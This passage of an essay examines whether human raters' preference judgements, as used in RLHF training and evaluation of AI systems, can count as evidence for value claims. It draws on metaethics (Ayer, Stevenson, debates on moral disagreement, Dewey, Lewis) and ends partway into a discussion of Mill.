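# Verifying value claims with human preference data when raters' evaluations persistently diverge

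## Value claims, preferences and evidence

A value claim is a claim that something is good, bad, better or worse. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether such claims can be true and what would count as evidence for them, because people who agree on the facts of a case often still disagree about which course of action is better. The question now matters in practice because companies that develop AI systems pay people, called raters or annotators, to compare and score the systems' answers. Developers use the recorded comparisons and scores, known as preference data, to shape how the systems behave and to measure how good they are. Whether a developer can justifiably draw a value claim from these data depends on what the ratings are evidence for.

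### One question, two answers

In a hypothetical example, a seriously ill user asks an AI system about their chances. Answer A states the odds frankly in its first sentence, while Answer B offers comfort first and then gives the same odds. Both are accurate. A developer asks 100 raters which answer is better, and 60 choose A and 40 choose B.

Four different claims lie close together here:

- This rater prefers A.
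- Most raters prefer A.
- A is better by a stated standard, for instance that a reader should be able to repeat the odds correctly after one reading.
- A is better.

"This rater prefers A" is a claim about a person, and that person's choices and explanations are evidence for or against it. What the rater says is not conclusive, because people can be confused about what they prefer, and a friend sometimes knows better (Rast 2024, *Better-Making Properties and the Objectivity of Value Disagreement*). "Most raters prefer A" also requires a count and, if the raters stand in for a wider public, a representative sample. "A is better by a stated standard" sounds evaluative, but a trial can test it. For example, if the standard is whether readers can repeat the odds, researchers can show each answer to enough readers and count how many can. All three claims are empirical, even where the evidence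 is hard to get.

The claim in dispute is "A is better", with no standard attached, and Rast's analysis locates the dispute fairly precisely. He argues that if one thing is better than another, it must have some property that the other lacks and that makes it better. P is a better-making property for a and b exactly when P(a) ∧ ¬P(b) → a ≻ b, where ≻ means "is better than". Observation can show whether one knife is sharper than another, or one answer easier to remember. But raters may agree about every such property of A and B and still disagree about which properties make an answer better, and how much each counts. Suppose they all score A at 5 for candour and 3 for comfort, and B at 3 for candour and 5 for comfort. If candour has weight c and comfort has weight k, A ranks higher when 5c + 3k > 3c + 5k, that is, when c > k, and raters cannot determine c and k by reading the two answers more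 closely.

Rast thinks that even this remaining dispute is objective, because each side's weights belong to a theory of what matters, and such theories can be compared on coherence and explanatory power, like theories in other fields. He may be right, but this doesn't guarantee that one theory will prove better than the others, and Rast allows that some value statements may have no acceptable justification at all.

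Rast is more persuasive on the difference between preferring and being better. Suppose a rater chooses A, and it later turns out that patients who read answers like A abandon their treatment. The rater will withdraw "A is better" and concede that it was false from the start, but "I preferred A" remains true of that day. Rast also holds that two people who prefer chocolate and vanilla ice cream do not really disagree, because each can accept the other's report of a taste. He admits that a subjectivist could go on calling tastes values, so the boundary is partly a matter of words. The distinction still matters for ratings, because some of the 60 may simply like plain speaking while others believe that a sick person has a right to it, and the dataset records their choices identically.

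Trying to close the gap by defining "better" in terms of the right standard faces an objection from G. E. Moore. He argued in 1903 that no such definition of "good" in natural terms succeeds, because one can always grant that a thing meets the standard and still sensibly ask whether it is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) gives the usual reply that people could sensibly ask whether water was H2O, even though it was. Moore's argument therefore leaves open whether some standard is correct, but nobody can establish which one is by consulting the meaning of "good".

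### Confirmation without proof

Evidence confirms a claim when it makes the claim more probable. In the standard probabilistic definition, which Hájek and Joyce give in *Confirmation*, evidence E confirms hypothesis H when P(H | E) > P(H). Proof requires evidence that rules out any possibility that the claim is false. Evidence seldom does this because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) explains, following Hume, many rival hypotheses usually remain logically compatible with everything we know.

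A claim can gain support in this sense and still be improbable. Hájek and Joyce use the example of a medical test. In round figures, suppose that one person in 100 has a disease, and that the test is positive for 90 per cent of those who have it and 9 per cent of those who do not. A positive result confirms the diagnosis by raising the probability of disease from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, but the diagnosis is still probably wrong.

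Bayes' theorem also shows that evidence E multiplies the odds of a hypothesis H against a rival H* by the ratio P(E | H) / P(E | H*). If the raters are a random sample of some public, the 60 votes are about 3,300 times as probable when 60 per cent of that public prefers A as when only 40 per cent does. The votes then strongly confirm that most of that public prefers A.

Support for "A is better" depends on a different ratio, the probability of the same vote if A is better divided by its probability if B is better. If people would have voted the same way in either case, the ratio is 1, and the vote is no evidence about which answer is better, however many raters take part. If instead each rater independently had a 51 per cent chance of picking the better answer, the ratio would be about 2.2, which is modest evidence for A. The counts do not show which of these situations holds, because that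 depends on what, if anything, makes "A is better" true and on how people's judgements are connected to it.

### Four positions on "A is better"

Philosophers disagree about what a sentence like "A is better" does. The names for their positions come from the study of moral judgements, but most non-cognitivists now extend their view to evaluative judgements in general, including this one.

Cognitivism is the view that value judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false. On this view, a rater who calls A better believes something about A, much as a rater who calls A shorter does. Some cognitivists, called error theorists, hold that no moral claim is true.

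The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* describes non-cognitivism as the view that value judgements are attitudes more like desire or approval than belief. On this view, a rater who calls A better expresses approval of A without reporting it. The entry compares this with booing, which expresses dislike without stating that one dislikes anything. Someone who thinks "A is better" means "I approve of A" is a cognitivist, because "I approve of A" is a report and can be false.

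Minimal moral realism denies both non-cognitivism and error theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* distinguishes it from robust realism, which adds that moral facts are objective. The robust view is the one usually at stake, and it holds that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels. If robust realism is right about our case and one answer is better, then either the 60 or the 40 are mistaken.

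The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines moral relativism as the view that the truth or justification of a moral judgement is relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. Harman's *What Is Moral Relativism?* describes a version in which the judgement implicitly refers to a speaker, a group or a set of standards. "A is better" then means "A is better by a particular standard", with the standard left unsaid, so both sides of a 60–40 split between raters can be right.

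These positions give different answers to the question about probability. A realist thinks there is a fact that ratings might make more or less probable. A relativist thinks there may be several such facts, one for each standard. A strict non-cognitivist thinks there is no such fact and treats the split between raters as what the philosopher C. L. Stevenson called disagreement in attitude. Many present-day non-cognitivists do call value judgements true in a thin sense, in which calling a judgement true adds nothing to making it, but it is far from obvious that ratings can be evidence of truth in this sense.

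Persistent disagreement among raters does not by itself show whether moral realism or one of its rivals is correct, since people also disagree in fields where nobody doubts that there are facts. *Against Coercion* (2026), a paper on AI alignment, argues that the lack of a list of values that all human experts would accept does not prove that there are no real values, though it does mean that nobody is currently training AI systems on such a list. Switching between realism and its rivals also does not remove bias from the data. According to *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026), biases such as sensitivity to wording are a problem for both sides, since a realist may record a bias as a moral fact and an anti-realist may preserve it as an attitude.

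### How ratings train and test an AI system

The main method for training on preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes its simplest form in four steps. First, raters rank alternative outputs by some criterion, such as helpfulness or harm. If several raters have judged the same outputs, the developer pools their rankings, for example by majority. The developer then uses the results to train a reward model, which scores any output by predicting how well it meets the criterion. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce high-scoring outputs. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, omit the reward model and train the language model directly on the rankings.

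In the case of the ill user, majority pooling turns 60 votes against 40 into the single label "A". A developer could instead pass on the share, 0.6, which preserves some information about the disagreement. Either way, the label affects more than this one pair, because the reward model also scores answers that no rater has seen. If the reward model learns to favor answers that lead with the odds, the system will tend to lead with them for other patients too, including any who would have sided with the 40.

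Developers also use preference data to evaluate systems. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one system's answer to another's. On this question, a system that answered like A would have a win rate of 60 per cent against one that answered like B. For safety, raters label material as harmful or harmless, or score its harm on a scale, and developers treat the majority label or mean score as the correct answer when they check a model. In both cases, developers treat a summary of raters' judgments as if it were a fact about quality or danger.

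Developers seldom explain what they take the ratings to be. Coyne sets out three possibilities. First, raters may extend the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to decide. Their votes then bear on whether A is better by the developer's standard, and the developer can overrule the 60 if it thinks they have misapplied that standard. Second, raters may supply evidence, either about some matter of fact or about what their community believes or prefers. Third, a representative group of raters may have authority similar to a small legislature's, so that its vote gives the developer a reason to train towards A without showing that A is better. A developer who wants only to know a community's preferences needs no claim stronger than "most raters prefer A". The vote has to confirm a value claim only if the developer treats it as evidence of which answer is in fact better.

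### What this use of ratings assumes

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identify three assumptions behind the standard method: each rater has a preference about the response, the task captures that preference, and pooling recovers the true signal when raters disagree. They think these assumptions hold well enough when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, have settled views, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons probably meet these conditions. For example, if answer B had got the odds wrong, few people would question whether the raters really preferred A.

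Raters may not have a preference at all. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for AI responses, Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who had scored the same exchange, a greeting and a stock reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. People have little reason to care about the reply to a greeting, so the example does not show that they lack views about candour towards the sick. But a rater who has never considered that subject may well form a view on the spot, and might form a different one in another mood. Settled views change too. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) observes that alignment methods often treat moral preferences as static despite psychological evidence that they are not, and asks whether a system should follow a person's earlier or later preference.

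Whether the task captures a preference depends heavily on its wording. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If raters are asked which answer to the ill user is more helpful, one who reads the word as "informative" will probably choose A, and one who reads it as "emotionally supportive" will probably choose B. Each may be correct by their own standard, and they may still agree about which answer is better overall. Asking them again would not expose the misunderstanding, because each would give the same answer as before.

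Pooling raters' judgements works as intended if the minority wanted what the majority wanted but made mistakes. If the minority weigh comfort more heavily, the majority label reflects who was in the group, and a different group could reverse it. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score the harm of prompts from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average than the rest, and that removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm label for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The choice of raters can therefore change the labels, but the new labels are not necessarily correct, because a person can be consistently wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether such filtering improves the reward model.

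Suppose, then, that the 100 raters understand "better" in the same way, make the same choices a month later, and accept the same facts about the odds, how patients react to such news and what they remember of it. Sixty still choose A and forty choose B. The ratings show that most of these raters prefer A. Do they also show anything about which answer is better?

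## Disagreement that remains when the facts are agreed

In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer claimed that a value word adds nothing to the factual content of a sentence. Someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that the other person stole the money, and the word "wrongly" expresses disapproval, as a horrified tone of voice would. If Ayer is right and the 100 raters agree on all the facts about the two answers, those who still disagree about which is better merely have different feelings about them and have nothing left to argue about. A few years later, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson gave a more careful account of what still divides such people.

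### Ayer's claim that nobody disputes about value

G. E. Moore argued that if value statements were about the speaker's feelings, people could not dispute about value. In Ayer's example, one man calls thrift a virtue and another calls it a vice. If each is describing his own feelings, both can be right and there is no dispute. Moore thought it obvious that people do dispute about value, and concluded that the theory was false. In Ayer's own theory, the two men express their feelings without describing them, but he admitted that they still do not contradict each other. He denied that this was a defect, because he thought people never really dispute about value.

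Ayer argued that when people dispute a question of value, they are really disputing the facts. We tell our opponent that he has mistaken someone's motive, misjudged the effects of an action or overlooked the circumstances. We do not try to show that he has the wrong feeling about a situation he has understood correctly. We hope that he will feel as we do once he sees the facts, and he usually does, because most of the people we argue with had the same moral education as we did. An opponent with a different moral education may accept every fact and still disagree. We then give up arguing and say that his moral sense is undeveloped, which Ayer regarded as mere abuse.

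Ayer allows that we can also argue from a principle our opponent already holds. If our opponent condemns all actions of a certain type, we can show that the disputed action is of that type. But Ayer holds that we cannot argue for the principle itself, and he challenges his readers to invent an argument about value that does not reduce to a question of logic or fact.

The challenge is hard to meet because Ayer counts arguments from consistency as logic. But such arguments can lead people to give up a basic value as well as apply one, which is more than he admits. A rater might choose A because sick people should always hear the plain truth, but also think that a doctor should respect a patient's wish not to be told. Pointing out the conflict takes only logic, yet the rater may respond by giving up the principle and keeping the view about the doctor. Logic does not determine which of the two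 the rater should give up, and another rater in the same position might keep the principle. Ayer is left with a narrower but still important claim, that logic and facts can expose a conflict among a person's values without deciding how to resolve it.

### Stevenson's wage dispute

Contrary to Ayer, the two men arguing over thrift do seem to disagree, and *Facts and Values* (Stevenson, 1963) explains how they can do so without contradicting each other. Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true. They disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other disfavours or favours less, so that their attitudes cannot both be satisfied. Friends who want to dine at different restaurants disagree in attitude. Two people who differ over whether most voters will favour a tax disagree in belief, even though the belief is about attitudes. Likewise, two developers who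 make different forecasts of the vote between A and B disagree in belief. A count will settle their disagreement, but it will not settle the disagreement in attitude between the 60 and the 40.

Stevenson adds that neither party is content to leave the other's belief or attitude as it is. This fits an argument better than a set of ratings, because raters usually work alone and never learn what the others chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* addresses this by distinguishing being in a state of disagreement from actively having one. Raters can be in that state without communicating, but only if their attitudes conflict, and the same 60–40 split could arise whether or not they do. If each rater was choosing the answer they would want to hear themselves, a system could give A to some patients and B to others without disappointing anyone. If raters were instead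 choosing how the system should answer everyone, one group would be disappointed whichever answer it gave.

Stevenson's main example is a dispute over pay. A union's representative says it is only right for the workers to get more, and the company's representative says they should get no more than they do now. The two may disagree in belief about how far the cost of living has risen, or about how much the company could pay and still make a profit. They also disagree in attitude, since one favors higher wages and the other opposes them.

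Stevenson thinks the disagreement in attitude dominates the argument because it determines which facts are relevant. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will reply that this is true but irrelevant, since it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude to the present wage. The attitudes also determine when the argument ends. If the company comes to favor higher pay while still doubting the union's figures on living costs, the union will stop arguing about the figures. If they agree on every fact but the company still opposes the rise, neither side will consider the matter settled. They may look for further facts, try to influence each other's emotions, or go to arbitration.

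Stevenson's argument about evidence can then be set out as follows:

- Evidence changes beliefs, and it changes attitudes only by changing beliefs.
- Two people can share all the relevant beliefs, make no error of reasoning, and still have opposed attitudes.
- A dispute about value ends only when the parties' attitudes agree.
- Therefore evidence cannot always settle a dispute about value.

Stevenson says it is logically possible for two people who agree on the facts to remain opposed because of temperament, early training or social status, but he declines to say how likely this is. He thinks it useful to assume that shared beliefs will bring shared attitudes, because the assumption leads people to keep looking for the facts on which they differ, but he finds no evidence that it is true. Yale denied him tenure in the 1940s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on him,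 the reason seems to have been his view that some ethical disputes may have no rational resolution.

### How well the premises hold up

The claim that evidence changes attitudes only by changing beliefs is plausible for evidence that people can put into words, such as a figure for the cost of living. It is less clearly true of experience. A rater who has spent a night on a hospital ward with a frightened patient may come to favour B without being able to name any new fact they learned. Stevenson could say that the rater has acquired a belief about what such fear is like, or that the night changed the rater's attitude much as a moving speech would, which he classes as non-rational. But if the experience counts as evidence in its own right, as John Dewey's view of value judgements suggests, then raters who agree on every stated fact may still have different evidence.

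Whether two people can share all the relevant beliefs and still disagree depends on whether value judgments count as beliefs. Cognitivists think that "A is better" is a belief, so on their view the 60 and the 40 do not share all their beliefs. To avoid assuming that cognitivism is false, the premise must be limited to non-evaluative beliefs, such as those about odds, effects and wording. A moral realist can accept that version. The conclusion is then that a dispute may continue after all the non-evaluative evidence has been considered. Whether there is any other kind of evidence about value remains open.

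The premise about how disputes end is the weakest of the three. Stevenson says only that an ethical argument "usually" ends when the attitudes agree. In the wage dispute, the company might give in because it fears a strike, and its representative might go home still convinced that the old wage was fair. The dispute over pay would then end without agreement about what is right. The reverse also seems possible, since a rater may like comforting answers and still admit that A is better. Stevenson replies to cases like this by imagining someone who agrees that what he did was wrong and is, for that very reason, more in favour of doing it again. Stevenson says we would not take his agreement seriously, because we wanted him to disapprove.

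That is convincing about a man who shows no disapproval at all, but less so about someone who disapproves of an action and is still tempted by it, as most people have been. The premise is most plausible if "attitude" means approval that a person would stand by, and a single click on the preferred answer may record something much weaker.

### Why an unsettled dispute may still have a true answer

If the argument succeeds, it shows that evidence may not bring people to agree, which is a fact about those people and not about the claim they dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) compares moral disputes, as realists see them, with a case in which Jane believes that the Earth is more than four thousand years old and Eric denies it. Even if Eric never changes his mind, the Earth's age stays the same.

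Agreement is equally poor proof of truth, because a fact can persuade everyone without confirming the claim at issue. Stevenson defined a reason as any statement of fact that a speaker thinks likely to change attitudes. His colleague Richard Brandt objected with the case of a man who turns against socialised medicine because he realises that praising it would get him thrown out of his favourite club. Hardly anyone would say that this realisation counts against socialised medicine. Stevenson answered that calling the consideration irrelevant is a value judgement about what ought to influence people, and that his job was only to describe what does. The answer is fair, but it means that his theory explains how minds change without addressing whether they change in the right direction.

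Ayer denied that value judgements are true or false, but he based this on the principle that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or experience could verify it, not on the fact that people disagree. Anyone who rejects that principle can accept his description of how arguments stop and still think that one of the two men is mistaken about thrift. Treating the judgements as attitudes also leaves some difficulties. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer, in *A Normative Theory of Disagreement*, point out that if value judgements resemble desires, it is puzzling that we so often regard people whose judgements differ as disagreeing. Björnsson, in *The significance of ethical disagreement for theories of ethical thought and talk*, finds that variation in ethical judgement creates problems for both cognitivist and non-cognitivist theories.

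An opponent of realism needs a further premise to conclude from persistent disagreement that there is no truth about the matter. One candidate, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disagreement attributes to David Wiggins, is that if something is true, people will tend to converge on it under favourable circumstances. A realist could avoid the argument by saying that moral facts are beyond our reach, but few want to, because facts that nobody could discover would be of little use. Most prefer to explain why people have not converged so far. Enoch argues in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism* that disagreement over what is right, wrong, good or bad does not undermine realism about such judgements.

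Sarah McGrath proposes that a person's belief is not knowledge if someone else denies it and the person has no more reason to think the other mistaken than to think themselves mistaken. By this test, perhaps none of the 100 raters knows which answer is better, even if one group is right. The principle does not require people to have perfect information. However, McGrath does not treat someone whose opinion is far out of line as an equal whose dissent counts, so her argument covers only questions on which informed opinion is fairly evenly divided.

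In 1987, William Tolhurst argued for a more sweeping conclusion from the mere possibility of disagreement: no moral belief, as realists understand such beliefs, is justified. He claimed that if a belief is justified, there could not be another person who is the same in every respect that matters to knowledge and who believes the opposite. But for any moral belief there could be such a person, with the same non-moral beliefs and equally good reasoning. Tolhurst judged the argument inconclusive. A realist can say that some people have a special ability to detect moral truth, though this is a large assumption. One can also reject his first premise and hold that the same evidence sometimes entitles two people to different conclusions. Even if the argument worked, it would show only that people's moral beliefs are unjustified, and unjustified beliefs can be true.

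### Has anyone found a radical disagreement?

Philosophers call a disagreement radical if it would persist in ideal conditions, in which everyone had full information and made no errors of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that "ideal" here means the best conditions human inquirers could hope to achieve. Scientific disputes are usually thought to come from missing evidence, bias or poor reasoning, and tend to disappear as these are put right. If some moral disputes would not disappear, ethics differs from science in a way that moral realists have to explain. Most realists agree that radical disagreements would trouble their view the most, and many doubt that there are any.

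Nobody has put two people in ideal conditions, so researchers have looked for disagreements that the obvious defects do not explain. Brandt made one of the earliest attempts in a study of the Hopi people of Arizona, published in 1954. He found differences in basic moral attitudes between the Hopi and white Americans that he thought no difference in factual belief could explain. In his best-known case, Hopi children caught birds and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long, and the adults did not object. Brandt looked for a belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain, but did not find one.

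Michele Moody-Adams doubts that an observer can establish that two groups differ only in their values. Two groups may agree that a bird feels pain and still understand the children's game differently, because people have beliefs about what kind of act it is as well as about its effects. An outsider's questions may not reveal these beliefs. Some of Brandt's informants remarked on his "hard questions," so they may also have been forming opinions on the spot. Moody-Adams's criticism shows how much Brandt had to rule out before he could claim that the Hopi and other Americans differed only in their values. It does not show that a hidden difference in belief existed, and Brandt did search for the most likely ones.

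The example that philosophers have discussed most in recent years comes from the social psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen. Certain kinds of violence among non-Hispanic white Americans are more common in the South than in the North. In 1996, Nisbett and Cohen attributed this difference to a culture of honour, which permits a harsh response even to a minor insult. Many early European settlers in the South came from herding communities, for instance in Scotland, where a man with a reputation for violent revenge was less likely to have his cattle stolen. On this account, the settlers' descendants kept the norm after they stopped herding.

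Nisbett and Cohen supported this with experiments. In one, they and their colleagues recruited white male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in the North or the South. An accomplice bumped into some of them in a corridor and swore at them. The researchers measured each student's cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, before and after. It rose by 79 per cent in the insulted southerners and 42 per cent in the other southerners, compared with 33 per cent in the insulted northerners and 39 per cent in the other northerners. In another experiment, the researchers sent employers around the country letters from an invented job applicant who admitted killing a man in a fight over an insult. Employers in the South and West replied more sympathetically than those in the North. Letters from an applicant who admitted stealing cars produced no such difference.

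The cortisol figures show that an insult upset southern students more, but not that they thought violence was justified. The letters are stronger evidence of that view, because the employers were responding to a description of the killing and its motive. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich tentatively conclude that the regional difference is a plausible candidate for a disagreement that would persist in ideal conditions. Northerners and southerners do not seem to have different information about insults, and it would be odd to suppose that one region reasons badly.

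Simon Fitzpatrick replies that the evidence is too thin even for cautious confidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Nisbett and Cohen's data don't show what would happen if southerners and northerners thought hard about their views and tried to make them coherent. This seems right, since the students in the corridor had a few seconds to react and the employers were answering a letter. The studies also compare group averages, so they don't identify a particular northerner and southerner who would still disagree after a long, well-informed conversation.

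*What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014) raises four objections to the idea that honour norms exist to deter attack, and instead describes honour as a system of rules for competing over prestige. This account widens the gap between honour and liberal morality, which in one respect helps Doris and Plakias. The paper nevertheless takes the lasting appeal of honour as a sign that there are several real values, which different societies weigh differently. A realist who accepts this can allow that two fully informed people might rank the same act differently without either inventing the values at stake.

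### How realists explain disagreement away

Realists have more general explanations of moral disputes. Richard Boyd, like many others, observes that moral disputes often rest on disputes about non-moral facts. For example, people may disagree about the death penalty because only some of them think it deters murder. Other disputes are only apparent. If one society accepts polygamy and another condemns it, both may be applying the same principle to their own circumstances. One could defend early herders this way, since the threat of revenge protected their cattle where no police force would. This defence doesn't help much with employers in the 1990s who replied kindly to a killer.

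Self-interest can also keep a dispute going. Someone who profits from a practice, or enjoys it, has a motive to resist any argument that it is wrong. Thomas Nagel and Russ Shafer-Landau think this may be why people disagree more in ethics than in fields where they have less at stake personally. Self-interest could explain much of the wage dispute, in which each side stands to gain by winning, but it explains little of the disagreement among raters, whose lives will be much the same whichever answer they choose.

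David Brink puts more weight on a lack of systematic reflection. Most people have never tried to adjust their moral principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. Derek Parfit makes a similar point about moral philosophers, although they have tried. He thinks that religion constrained moral reasoning for most of its history, much as it once constrained science, and that people have pursued secular moral reasoning for only a short time. He therefore considers it not irrational to hope that philosophers will eventually agree.

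Each of these explanations fits some real disputes, but none shows that every dispute has a cause of this kind. Parfit's hope is compatible with almost any amount of disagreement today. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, rejects two such explanations, one of which is that the parties to these disputes really share the same moral values. Realists of the kind it discusses admit that some disagreements would count against their view, but deny that anyone has found one yet.

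### Why the claim is hard to test

Showing that a disagreement is radical requires showing that it would survive the removal of every defect, and philosophers do not agree on what counts as a defect. They all include missing information and faulty logic, but they disagree about emotion. Suppose a rater chooses B out of pity for the patient. Peter Singer and others regard emotion as a common source of distortion in moral judgement, so they would ask the rater to set the pity aside and judge again. On accounts such as Martha Nussbaum's, emotions can help people see what matters in a situation, so raters who felt no pity might be the ones who missed something.

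Brink's demand for more reflection raises a similar problem. Descriptions of the method are vague, so it is hard to tell whether someone has applied it competently, and philosophers disagree about whether people should use it at all. Brian Leiter and others point to disputes among moral philosophers, who have reflected more than most people. But a defender of eventual agreement can always say that these philosophers have not reflected enough, or not in the right way. If reaching the correct answer is the only sign of having reflected enough, then everyone who reflects enough will agree by definition, and no observation could count against the claim. The opposing side can also reach its conclusion too easily, since anyone who refuses to count a lack of reflection as a defect will find radical disagreements everywhere.

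What we can infer from persistent disagreement depends on how complete the list of defects is. Suppose we start with even odds that a dispute is radical, then give the parties the facts and correct their reasoning, and they still disagree. If these remedies would have ended 60 per cent of non-radical disputes, the probability that this one is radical rises from 50 to about 71 per cent. If they would have ended only 10 per cent, because most such disputes come from defects that nobody thought to remove, the probability rises to about 53 per cent. With an unfinished list, we have no good estimate of the share of non-radical disputes that the remedies would end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry therefore considers it premature to estimate confidently how much moral disagreement is radical.

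The conditions set for the 60 and the 40 exclude misunderstanding, inconsistency and factual error, but the split might still come from a lack of reflection or a failure to imagine what it is like to receive bad news. A developer could reasonably report that the raters still disagreed after checks for the first three problems. To call the disagreement radical, the developer would also need to know how these raters would judge after years of thought and experience.

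## Testing a value judgement by acting on it

Stevenson's argument left open whether there is evidence about value besides the ordinary facts. The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) thought people gather such evidence whenever they act on a value judgement and see whether they value the results. If he was right, the 60 raters and the 40 could agree on every stated fact and still lack important evidence, because reading an answer about one's chances is very different from living with it.

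### Valuing and evaluating

In Dewey's narrow sense, valuing something means liking or disliking it in a way that involves a tendency to act, such as reaching for it or pushing it away. Evaluating it means asking whether one ought to value it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy*, a child who shouts "goody!" at an ice cream cone values it, and one who says "I like ice cream" reports valuing it, but neither has made a value judgement. That comes when something interrupts the habit, such as when the ice cream runs out and someone has to decide whether getting more is worth a trip to the shop.

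Dewey compared valuing with eating. People often eat what is in front of them without considering whether it is food, but if they judge it to be food, they are predicting what it will do once swallowed. Similarly, he thought, judging a thing good means considering it together with its consequences. People's desire for something only raises the question of whether it is desirable. A rater who clicks on A because it reads well may have done little more than say "goody". To evaluate A in Dewey's sense, the rater must ask what would come of answering patients that way.

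The boundary between enjoying something and appraising it is blurred. Eames (1961), in *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey’s Theory of Valuation*, points out that Dewey sometimes described enjoyment as passing "insensibly" into appraisal, and sometimes described a felt difficulty that prompts inquiry. Dewey later admitted that he had separated the two too sharply and called the difference one of emphasis. Many ratings probably fall in between, since a rater can like an answer and also briefly consider its effects.

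### A value judgement as a prediction

On Dewey's account, to make a value judgement is to predict that acting in a certain way would have certain consequences and that one would value them. One tests the judgement by acting on it. The judgement gains support if both predictions hold, and one has a reason to revise it if either fails.

The encyclopedia's main example is a lactose-intolerant woman who eats ice cream out of habit and gets a stomach ache. Once she discovers the cause, she can give up ice cream, take pills that prevent the symptoms, or buy a lactose-free kind. She considers whether the pills have side effects and whether the lactose-free kind tastes good. She then concludes that eating lactose-free ice cream is better than eating ordinary ice cream, with or without the pills.

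She hypothesizes that lactose-free ice cream will spare her the ache and taste just as good, while pills would be a nuisance. To test this, she might eat it for a month. If the ache returns, her causal prediction was wrong. If she feels well but dislikes the taste so much that she leaves the tub in the freezer, her causal prediction was right but she misjudged what she would value. Either result counts against her judgement, but neither shows exactly how to revise it. A returning ache might mean that lactose was never the problem, just as a failed treatment may lead a doctor to reconsider the diagnosis.

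A good month confirms her judgement in the ordinary probabilistic sense. Suppose such a month is 90 per cent probable if the lactose-free kind will suit her in the long run and 30 per cent probable if it will not. If she started at even odds, the odds that it will suit her are now three to one. But she also judged it better than the pills, which she hasn't tried. Dewey accepted such limits, holding that even the best-confirmed value judgements are provisional because circumstances change and nobody knows the results of untried alternatives.

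Dewey's account also gives raters a way to investigate how much candour and comfort should count, which rereading the two answers could not settle. He discusses a man who usually cares more about durability and price than style but now needs a suit for job interviews. The man may decide that style matters more than usual because he has to impress, or that durability hardly matters because he will wear the suit only once. He has to work out the weights by considering what this suit is for, rather than relying on his old priorities. Similarly, candour may deserve more weight when a patient must choose a treatment this week than when the patient has already chosen, so two raters who disagree about the weights may be imagining different patients.

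### Which value judgements can be mistaken

The Harvard philosopher C. I. Lewis gave a more exact version of this approach in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). He rejected non-cognitivism and argued that value statements are as open to evidence as other empirical statements. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his three classes, which apply to ice cream as follows:

| Kind of statement | Example | Can it be mistaken? |
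|---|---|---|
| Expressive: conveys value found directly in present experience | "This tastes good", said while eating | No, although the speaker can lie |
| Terminating: predicts such an experience if one acts in a certain way | "If I take another spoonful, I'll enjoy it" | Yes, and one trial can settle it |
| Non-terminating: attributes value to an object because it can produce such experiences | "This ice cream is good" | Yes, and no number of trials fully verifies it |

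Lewis thought expressive statements had to be certain because nothing could be probable unless something was certain. Nelson Goodman replied that the starting points of knowledge need only some credibility of their own, which later experience can raise or lower. Goodman's weaker requirement is enough for Dewey's test, and it suits ratings better because people can misdescribe how an answer struck them.

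Lewis's distinction also applies to the PRISM rater who gave one exchange three very different scores. If each score expressed how the reply felt at that moment, all three may have been accurate. They conflict only when treated as judgements of how good the reply is, which is how a developer uses them.

Lewis distinguished the success of an act from its justification. If the woman with the ice cream had good reason to expect she would enjoy it and was disappointed, her choice was justified but unsuccessful. A rater's choice can likewise be justified by good evidence about patients before anyone has checked how patients respond.

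Some value judgements cover more than a single experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis*, Lewis denied that the value of hearing a symphony is the sum of the values of its movements, and he thought the ultimate good is a life found good in the living of it. Nobody experiences a whole life at one moment, so a judgement about how an experience contributes to it relies on memory and expectation, and can be wrong. A patient might find answer A painful to read but decide a year later that reading it was one of the better things to happen in a bad year, which a score given after one minute could not reflect.

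### Mill's life as an experiment

John Stuart Mill used the phrase "experiments in living" for trying out different ways of life. *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (Schliesser, 2024) describes a 1991 paper in which Elizabeth Anderson treats Mill's life as the model case. Mill's father brought him up on the doctrines of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasures do not differ in quality. In the autumn of 1826, when he was 20, Mill could no longer enjoy anything. *Mill on Ethics & Religion* quotes his later account of being left "without any real desire for the ends" he had been trained to pursue.

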